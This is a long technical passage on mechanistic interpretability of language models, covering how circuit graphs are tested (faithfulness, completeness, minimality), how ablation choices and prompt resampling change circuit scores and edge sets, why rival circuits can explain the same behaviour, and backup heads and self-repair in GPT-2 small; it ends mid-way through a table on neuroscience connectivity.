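For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found that the heads that copy the name attend to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. The feature that marks "Sally" as an aunt's name comes through earlier heads, which match "first name" features at "Sally" with "title before a name" features at "Aunt". This is the previous-token step in the classic account, but here the heads also respond to the kind of word. The analysis leaves out the effect of word position, which probably matters too. When the researchers suppressed the aunt's-name features only in the keys of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical aunts' names. This required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer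 than half as many when the other heads' attention was frozen, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

For the question about the war, the important heads attend to "correct answer" features on the option with 1945. But the researchers couldn't trace how the model identified this option as correct, because error nodes again obscured the inputs from other tokens.

The method explains scores better than it explains attention. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word because that word's score is high or because the other scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but have to look for the important negative ones by hand.

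In their most surprising case, the explanation again depended on individual heads. They asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" fed the features that led to "Yes" or "No", but different heads carried the edges. The differences between the two sets of input features didn't explain the different answers. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished a correct sum, 18 + 5 = 23, from an incorrect one, 18 + 6 = 23.

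## How much does the graph depend on the way it is tested?

A published graph depends on how it was tested as well as on the model. Researchers choose what to replace, which values to substitute, and which words and prompts to use. Different choices can change the score a graph gets and the graph a search returns.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually judge a circuit by three properties. To define them for a graph, let F(E) be the model's score, such as its logit difference, when the edges in E work normally and every other edge carries its counterfactual value. Let M be the set of all edges in the model.

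- *Faithfulness*: the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so F(E) ≈ F(M).
- *Completeness*: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Removing any set of edges K from the circuit should then give about the same score as removing K from the full model, so F(E without K) ≈ F(M without K).
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains nothing superfluous, so removing any one edge from E makes the match with the model worse.

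Suppose a small network computes A = x, B = A + x and y = A + B. When x is 1, A is 1, B is 2 and y is 3. When x is 0, all three are 0. A researcher claims that the wiring is x → A → B → y, which leaves out the edges from x to B and from A to y.

Ablating the nodes outside this circuit leaves the output at 3, because A and B are both inside it, so the circuit scores 100%. Ablating the edges outside it leaves B with only A's value of 1 and y with only B's value of 1, so the output falls to 1 and the circuit scores 33%. Only the edge ablation tests the claimed wiring. The circuit is also incomplete, since removing the edge from A to B gives an output of 0 in the circuit but 2 in the full model. It is still minimal, because removing any of its three edges lowers its output from 1 to 0.

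The three properties can conflict. In the earlier network where either of two signals, a or b, is enough to produce the output, a graph with only the edge from a is faithful and minimal. It isn't complete, because removing that edge stops the behaviour in the circuit but not in the model. A graph with both edges is faithful and complete, but it isn't minimal, because removing either one alone changes nothing. So no graph of this network has all three properties. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which take over when the usual heads are removed, cause the same problem. One solution is a weaker minimality, in which an edge only has to matter once some other edges are removed.

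### One circuit, many scores

In the early studies of language models, nearly every team designed its own test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven of these studies and found that no two made all the same choices. The studies differed in the size of the components, the substitute values, the token positions, and whether they replaced nodes, edges or whole paths. They also differed in whether they removed or restored the normal signal, and whether they intervened on the circuit or on everything outside it.

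Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit for sentences about Mary and John to see how much the testing method matters. It had scored 87% on the original test, which replaced the nodes outside the circuit with averages at specific token positions.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
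| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The test that best matches the original claim ablates edges at specific token positions. The circuit's median score on this test was well over 100%, so the circuit alone favored the right name by a wider margin than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues find this concerning, and point out that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in their circuit if they had seen such a score.

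It is also hard to reconcile with the 50% that Variengien found when he tested the routes in the same diagram. In one experiment the circuit does too little, and in the other it does too much. This could be because one experiment used whole routes and the other single edges, or because one reports a mean and the other a median.

The last row of the table matters because the circuit matches the full model on average but not on many single prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average. But its scores on the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, some prompts gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to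 50 percentage points.

A component's label can also depend on the prompts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes Python documentation, and under edge ablation it scored much better when the replacement values were averages than when they came from another prompt. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When averages replaced all the model's normal activations, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When the replacements came from a prompt about another athlete, neither the model nor the circuit was ever right, because that athlete always played a different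 sport and the substituted values carried the wrong answer. Miller and colleagues don't count this result against the researchers who found the circuit, who only wanted to locate where recall happens.

The choice of ablation can even determine which graph is correct. Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC on two compiled networks, one of which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. In that network, an edge from the input to an attention head carries only the token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Zeroing the edge destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge, but the edge can be left out if the ablation instead substitutes its value from another prompt, which leaves the information intact.

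Conmy and colleagues included such edges in their reference graphs but searched with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues made the reference graphs and the search consistent, ACDC and two other methods they had adapted to score edges recovered the graphs perfectly. So ACDC's poor result with realistic substitutes, described earlier, came from the reference graph, not the algorithm.

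Practice has partly changed since these experiments. The 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, for example, scores every method's edges with the same test. Even with a fixed test, the right choice of ablation depends on the researcher's question. Miller and colleagues suggest ablating with zeros if the researcher wants the circuit to include the step where the model decides to output a name at all, and with averages if the researcher takes that step for granted.

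### How stable is a list of edges?

The comparisons so far changed the test but kept the graph the same. Researchers can also repeat the search and compare the resulting graphs, usually with the Jaccard index. This is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two searches return 100 edges each and share 60, there are 140 distinct edges in total, so the index is 60/140, or about 0.43.

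Two graphs can have the same nodes but share no edges. For example, if one graph has the edges A → C and B → D and the other has A → D and B → C, both connect the same four components, but the overlap index is 1 for the nodes and 0 for the edges.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 model. They changed only the prompts, keeping the model and method fixed. In the main experiment, they drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the search on each dataset. They also tried newly generated and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of edge sets.

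| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
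| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80. The researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement, so it is fairer to compare the averages for the first five rows only, which are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. With resampled prompts, two graphs typically overlap about as little as in the invented example.

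Surprisingly, resampling the old prompts changed the graph more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, even though individual edges fluctuate. Another possible explanation is that a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so each search has fewer distinct prompts to work with. On the names task, the circuits for the Instruct model disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts after resampling but on only 22% with new prompts. That is a large gap for resampling alone to cause, so something else may also have differed between the runs.

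To find the source of the variation, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The effects typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean. With the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They conclude that an edge's importance is not a fixed property of the edge.

This is true of a single prompt, but averaging over many prompts helps a good deal. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. The larger problem is probably the selection step, where a small change in score can move an edge across the cutoff.

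The graph depends on the search settings at least as much as on the prompts. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one group of settings produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure of faithfulness gave almost no reason to prefer either.

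In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the same year-comparison task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and very few of those appeared regularly. Their list of frequencies shows four edges in more than 80% of the circuits, although the accompanying text says seven. Another edge, in 79.7% of the circuits, runs from head 8.3 to the query of head 9.9. Merullo and colleagues couldn't determine the purpose of this connection, but its frequency here suggests that it may help the model compare years.

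Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. In the table, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement passes. The threshold is harder to meet for small graphs. Two sets of six edges that share five have an index of 5/7, or 0.71, and many of the Llama circuits for the names task had fewer than ten edges. The index also weights all edges equally, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it could miss a stable core when the edges around it change.

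### Do two models share a circuit?

Researchers can reach different conclusions about whether two models solve a task in the same way depending on whether they compare the models' heads or their connections. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) tests this on artificial proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The model has to predict the next command from a short list of assumptions and a goal. Four tasks need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. Five combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" when nothing is known about r. The researchers know the exact structure of each task because the rules stay fixed while names and irrelevant assumptions vary at random.

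They trained transformers with 8 layers and about 416 million parameters, some dense and others with 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights held at zero. They trained three models at each level, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. From each model they extracted three kinds of graph:

- a compact core, made up of the attention outputs and MLP neurons that are enough to keep the prediction correct;
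- a wider graph that also includes the parts that read, route and write information;
- a pruned graph, the smallest one tested that keeps the loss within a set limit.

The main comparison was between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. The researchers ranked the heads by how many of the selected connections passed through them and compared each model's top ten. On problems that both models solved, the average Jaccard index was 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight of the ten heads. But many heads had equal counts, and the software broke ties by the heads' order in the list, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the graphs or the counts, the index fell to 0.028.

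The analysis of connections grouped edges by layer, by the types of component at each end, and by whether those components also belonged to the circuits for the simpler tasks. On solved problems, the ten highest-scoring groups had an overlap index of 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. On problems the models narrowly failed, the figures were 0.142 and 0.137. Neither difference is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the overlap is equal to chance. At the other levels of sparsity, the overlap on solved problems was above the average for random groups.

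| Comparison, on solved problems | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Heads, ties settled by list order | 0.666 |
| Heads, ties settled at random | 0.028 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 |

A high index can be equally uninformative. When the researchers repeated the extraction on the same model, the groups of connections had an index of 0.78–0.80, but random groups in the sparse model reached 0.75–0.77.

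They also scored individual weights with a method that produced no ties at the cutoff. The top ten heads had an index of 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random choice among the model's 1,024 heads, and the top individual weights had no overlap. The scores seem sound, since removing the highest-ranked weights raised the loss more than removing matched random ones in 16 of 18 cases. These removals were also the study's most direct test of connections by intervention.

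These results show that the original agreement between heads was an artefact, but they are weaker evidence that the two models work differently. The heads within a layer have no natural order, so two separately trained models could do the same thing with differently numbered heads. An index based on head numbers, or on individual weights, would not detect that similarity. The groups of connections avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on head numbers.

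Other conclusions were more stable. The researchers started reinforcement learning from models trained on all the tasks, only the simple ones or only the combined ones, and ranked the three conditions by the size of their graphs. The ranking stayed the same when they extracted the core again, and whether they treated queries and keys as one node or two in the larger graphs, but it changed when they tightened the limit on the loss from 0.08 to 0.04.

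In two versions of the experiment, models first trained on all the tasks gained the most from reinforcement learning, improving by 24.6 and 31.3 percentage points on the combined tasks. They also had the largest share of "bridge" nodes, which belong to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its parts. Their shares were 34.3% and 16.1%, compared with at most 5.4% in the other conditions. The version with the larger gain had the smaller share, so the gain does not simply rise with the share of bridge nodes.

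Removing all the bridge nodes from a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or more. This is reasonable evidence that the nodes matter for combining rules, but the experiment did not test their connections.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which graph they extracted, the cutoff, how they broke ties, the random baseline, and whether they compared heads or connections.

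### Proposed remedies

Two position papers from 2026 argue for more disclosure of this kind. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a causal claim needs stated assumptions as well as a good score. For activation patching, they list three: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight relied at least partly on a measure such as faithfulness in place of stated assumptions.

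Their second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. It is much weaker evidence than the first, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The first audit isn't fully reliable either. It criticizes Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit covers all the pathways, but Wang and colleagues had tested this and reported signs that it didn't. The audit examines what researchers write and doesn't test any components or edges.

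Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticism and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines for auditors. They describe two studies that explained the same mechanism in contradictory ways. A third study showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made them incomparable. The draft guidelines include running a method on random models, using several sets of prompts and reporting failures. They also include a minimality condition, under which removing any component from the circuit must worsen its match with the model. As written, the condition applies only to components, so a graph could meet it even if no individual edge had been tested.

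A more direct remedy is to compare a circuit with random ones, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced formal tests for this. If a circuit of 100 edges recovers 80% of the behaviour, for example, the researcher can draw many random circuits of the same size and count how many recover at least as much. The comparison works for sets of components or of edges, but most random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small contain no complete route from the input to the output, so a circuit can beat them easily. Random circuits that do connect the two are a harder control. Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests also take the circuit as given, so they don't show whether another sample of prompts would have produced a different one.

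*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses another weakness. Researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop sampling when it looks good, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. The paper instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. With a standard formula, these intervals are much wider. After 2,000 samples, the margin of error is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an ordinary interval calculated the same way. A second method, which adapts to how much the scores vary, reduces the margin to about 0.005.

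In GPT-2 small, this method needed 102 samples to certify that a 13-head circuit for the names task recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, while the standard formula needed 1,875. But a circuit of three name movers passed the same test after 110 samples, with an estimated recovery of 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for all 13 heads. The experiment is a form of denoising, so the name movers' restored outputs already contain whatever the earlier heads contributed. A circuit can therefore get a precise, high score while leaving out most of the route. The score is also capped at 100%, so it can't show the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found.

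The guarantee applies only to the chosen intervention. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee tested a compressed version by swapping some of its internal values for those from another image. The compressed version agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The same bounds could apply to a score from ablating every edge outside a claimed graph, but the GPT-2 small experiments tested only sets of attention heads.

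## Can different graphs explain the same behaviour equally well?

Published graphs disagree partly because of small samples and arbitrary settings, which better measurement could fix. But even if researchers could measure every effect exactly, several graphs might pass the same test, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy a + b = 10. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect data would determine it, and a circuit may not be identifiable.

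### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The researchers listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

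They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if swapping in values from another input always had the same effect on the network as on the formula. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total.

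The largest of these numbers is of little use for comparing wiring, because interpretations of the same circuit differ only in how they label its activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if anything above 0.25 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only values above 0.75 count. The 85 circuits do differ in wiring, but some may be copies of others with a harmless edge added, since they only had to give correct answers and didn't have to be minimal.

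Méloux and colleagues mostly discuss stricter criteria rather than test them. Preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for every part it leaves out.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from formulas. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

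### From small networks to language models

Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so it isn't clear whether they should have more alternative explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the part they searched was hardly bigger than the XOR network. The result shows that the problem persists with more natural data, but it provides little evidence about the effect of scale.

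*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves more generally that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The proof relies on the enormous number of possible circuits. Suppose 20 edges each add between 0 and 1 to a score. These edges have 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets, each with a total between 0 and 20. If we divide that range into 20,000 equal intervals, each contains the totals of more than 50 subsets on average, so many different subsets must have nearly the same total. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives, such small differences don't change the model's prediction.

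Coincidences are rarer in a real model because its components write vectors instead of single numbers, but a real model also has far more edges where they could occur. The theorem shows only that alternatives exist. Some may be too large to be useful, or may stop matching the model when a researcher removes the same parts from both.

Trained language models also provide direct evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families, using questions in ordinary language. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. These tests covered sets of neurons, not the connections between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2024 finding that relates more closely to connections, in which several interchangeable pathways in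 Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

Some graphs that seem to explain the same behaviour may explain slightly different ones. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for two variants of the same task worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs.

### When removal and restoration find different edges

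Two signals that do the same job are enough for different graphs to explain a behaviour equally well. Let y = max(A, B), where A and B are both 1 on the reference input and both 0 on the counterfactual one. The table compares this function with two others. A and B are interchangeable in all three, so the results for B are the same as for A.

| Experiment | y = max(A, B) | y = min(A, B) | y = A + B |
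|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference run, A removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run, A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The maximum works like the OR gate described earlier, so only restoration finds its edges. The minimum works like the AND gate, so only removal finds its edges. Both experiments find both edges of the sum. Two researchers could therefore draw different graphs of the same network without either making an error. For the maximum, a graph with either edge alone is faithful.

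Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to classify edges. They run a search twice, once by removal and once by restoration. An edge found only by removal is an AND edge, one found only by restoration is an OR edge, and one found by both is an "ADDER" edge. They apply this to GPT-2 small, using ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP) and edge pruning as the search methods.

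In the ACDC circuit for sentences about Mary and John, the OR edges into a head came almost entirely from heads that shared a function, such as several induction heads that fed one S-inhibition head. The AND edges usually came from heads with different functions, such as an S-inhibition head and an induction head that both fed a name mover. If this is typical, many rival graphs differ only in which of several similar heads they include, and a diagram that groups heads by function would look the same for all of them.

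Searches that combined removal and restoration also gave more consistent results than searches that used removal alone. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 1,000 edges from different random seeds on the names task. With the combined search, the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed fell by about 90 for edge pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Overall, the combined circuits were no more faithful than those from removal alone, as expected if either of two interchangeable edges is enough.

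The labels, and therefore the proportions of each edge type, depend partly on the search method. Chen and colleagues assume that removal and restoration should return the same number of edges, because some ADDER edges get the wrong label if one circuit is much larger. In GPT-2, ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three types, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges.

Real signals may not fit the three types either. Suppose y is the maximum of two inputs, A = 1 and B = 0.6. Removing A lowers y to 0.6, but removing B changes nothing. If both are removed, restoring either one raises y from 0. The method would therefore call A an ADDER edge and B an OR edge, although both feed the same function.

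### Backup heads and self-repair

In the maximum, both signals are present in the normal run, whereas a backup component contributes little until something else fails. For example, let B = 1 − A and y = A + B. When A is 1, B is 0 and y is 1. If an experimenter sets A to 0, B rises to 1 and y doesn't change, because the intervention has activated a connection that was idle. If the experimenter also holds B at 0, y falls to 0, which shows that A matters.

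Wang and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in GPT-2 small by accident. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they removed the three they knew of at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching into the logits with those three still removed. Heads that had previously contributed little were now the main contributors. The negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it.

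The boundary of the backup group is somewhat arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect of more than 2% after the removal. Four of the eight normally behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. All eight respond to the removal, which would be hard to see in an intact model.

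These heads also show that a faithfulness score is limited evidence for choosing between circuits. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. When they removed whole classes of heads, the smaller circuit matched the model less closely than the larger one did, because the model could compensate for the missing heads and the smaller circuit couldn't. But a targeted search for the most damaging removals found similarly large errors in both circuits.

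Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and, separately, by how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

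They expected the replacement to have at least as large an effect as the direct contribution, since it should also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the effect was smaller. In their published examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after they replaced an earlier one, while the contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed. Later MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less.

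Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer adds 3 to the right answer's logit, a backup adds 0 and a later MLP layer subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Without that layer, the backup adds 2 and the MLP layer subtracts only 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The layer contributed 3 directly, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.5 because the other two components make up the other 2.5.

Later work suggests that some compensation comes from layers' normal behaviour. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. They do this on nearly all tokens, even in undamaged models. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.

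When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output became positively similar to it in some layers, especially early ones, and so partly replaced it. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally reaches, and that a separate self-repair mechanism may be responsible for the replacement. GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks the regular pattern of correction, so that pattern can't explain every case of self-repair.

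Path patching avoids some of the problem. When it tests a direct edge to the logits, it freezes the other heads, so they can't compensate. But when the receiver is an earlier head, everything after that head is recomputed in the final run, and backup heads can still hide part of the effect.

Whether edges into backup heads belong in a graph depends on the graph's purpose. A graph of how GPT-2 small normally outputs "Mary" can leave most of them out, but a graph meant to predict what happens when someone disables the name movers has to include them.

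### What should researchers do with rival graphs?

Researchers could keep adding requirements until only one graph passes. This makes most sense when the goal is to disable a behaviour by cutting a connection, because an overlooked second route would let the behaviour continue. Requiring completeness helps here because it rules out a graph that omits one of two interchangeable edges.

But completeness is hard to test, because a circuit with 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets to remove, and a circuit with hundreds of edges has far more. Even if every subset could be tested, more than one graph might remain. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them.

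It may be more realistic to accept several graphs and report the edges they share. These edges don't depend on which graph a particular search returned. But this approach leaves out interchangeable edges. If the output needs either A or B, a graph with only A and a graph with only B have no edges in common. This also happens outside toy examples. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* cites a very sparse circuit in a large language model in which no single edge is indispensable. Reporting "A or B", as the labels used by Chen and colleagues allow, would keep this information.

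The shared parts can also be too general to explain much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for individual prompts in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits for the same task shared many components, and removing these lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But circuits for unrelated tasks contained largely the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied too much from prompt to prompt to describe the task as a whole. The study compared components and did not test whether shared edges would be more informative.

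The remaining option is to count two graphs as equally good if they agree on everything a researcher wants to predict or change. This approach can still reject a graph that shows only A feeding the maximum, because that graph wrongly implies that removing A would stop the output.

The main weakness of judging a graph by its predictions is that someone has to decide which predictions count. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method for finding where a model represents a variable. Critics argued in 2023 that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the model. Both sides could be right, because a graph can be good enough for steering a model but wrong about how the model works without intervention.

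In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models work alike without first describing how either works. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible model, so they create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't alter the mechanism. They then count two models as similar if a linear transformation can closely map one's internal activations onto the other's.

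The test measures whether a model is closer to its own variant or to the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same procedure scored high against one another. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and sorting against counting scored only 0.01, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity.

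On sentences about two names, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found similar circuits within each family and different circuits across families. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

If the test is reliable, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But the problem of rival graphs remains, because the researcher needs a circuit to decide which components are safe to change when making variants. Another equally faithful circuit would lead to different variants, and the score might change too. The test also compares whole models by their activations, so a high score doesn't establish that they share any particular edge. Repeating the test with variants made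 from each rival circuit would at least show whether the choice of circuit affects the result.

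## What does a wiring diagram leave unexplained?

An arrow from A to B shows that B uses A's output, but not what B does with it. If both are 1 on the reference input, B could be copying A, squaring it or checking whether it is above zero. Raising A to 3 would show which, because B would become 3, 9 or 1. Even someone who knew every operation in a network might not know why carrying them out in that order gives the right answer.

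### From wiring to a procedure

Mechanistic Validity requires three kinds of evidence for a claim about what a component does. The researcher states the operation precisely enough to calculate its output ("it copies tokens" is too vague), then compares the calculated output with the real one on inputs that weren't used to work out the operation. Finally, the researcher replaces the component with the stated operation and checks that the behaviour persists. Knowing when a component is active isn't enough, because a head that responds to computer code could do many different things with it.

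The site's example is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. According to the site, when the model already gives a token a high probability, the head subtracts a multiple of the vector that raises that token's logit. The site also says that this formula works on random text and that a simplified version of the head preserves the logit difference "to within 95%". It cites no study for these results, so they are best read as an illustration.

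A 95% standard can also be too easy to meet. When Wang and colleagues removed three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Replacing those three heads with an operation that always returned zero would have worked about as well as keeping them. A replacement test is therefore informative only if deleting the component clearly harms performance.

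To claim that a model follows a whole procedure, a researcher also has to show how the operations fit together. The site's *Algorithmic Mode* page requires path patching between the steps and a test that the procedure reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the model. It rejects "duplicate-token heads fire, then S-inhibition heads fire, then name-mover heads fire" as a description of a procedure, because every transformer runs its layers in order.

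The page's improved version specifies an operation for each step but gets one wrong. It describes the S-inhibition heads as writing a vector that directly lowers the repeated name's logit. Wang and colleagues found that these heads instead act on the name movers' queries, changing where the name movers attend. The mistake is easy to find because the claim is precise enough to test directly, by path patching from the S-inhibition heads to the logits.

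*Algorithmic Mode* treats the reason a procedure works as a further claim, which requires showing that the model makes errors where the procedure should fail. For example, Gao and colleagues found a circuit in a sparse model that averages the signal for opening brackets. This works because nested lists usually contain more opening brackets, and the model fails on very long lists, as this explanation predicts. The explanation depends on a fact about lists as well as facts about the network, so a wiring diagram cannot provide it.

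### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists, who have worked with wiring diagrams for much longer than interpretability researchers have, use "connectivity" for three different relations. The last column of the table lists a rough equivalent for each in a transformer.

| Kind | What an edge means in the brain | Rough equivalent in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
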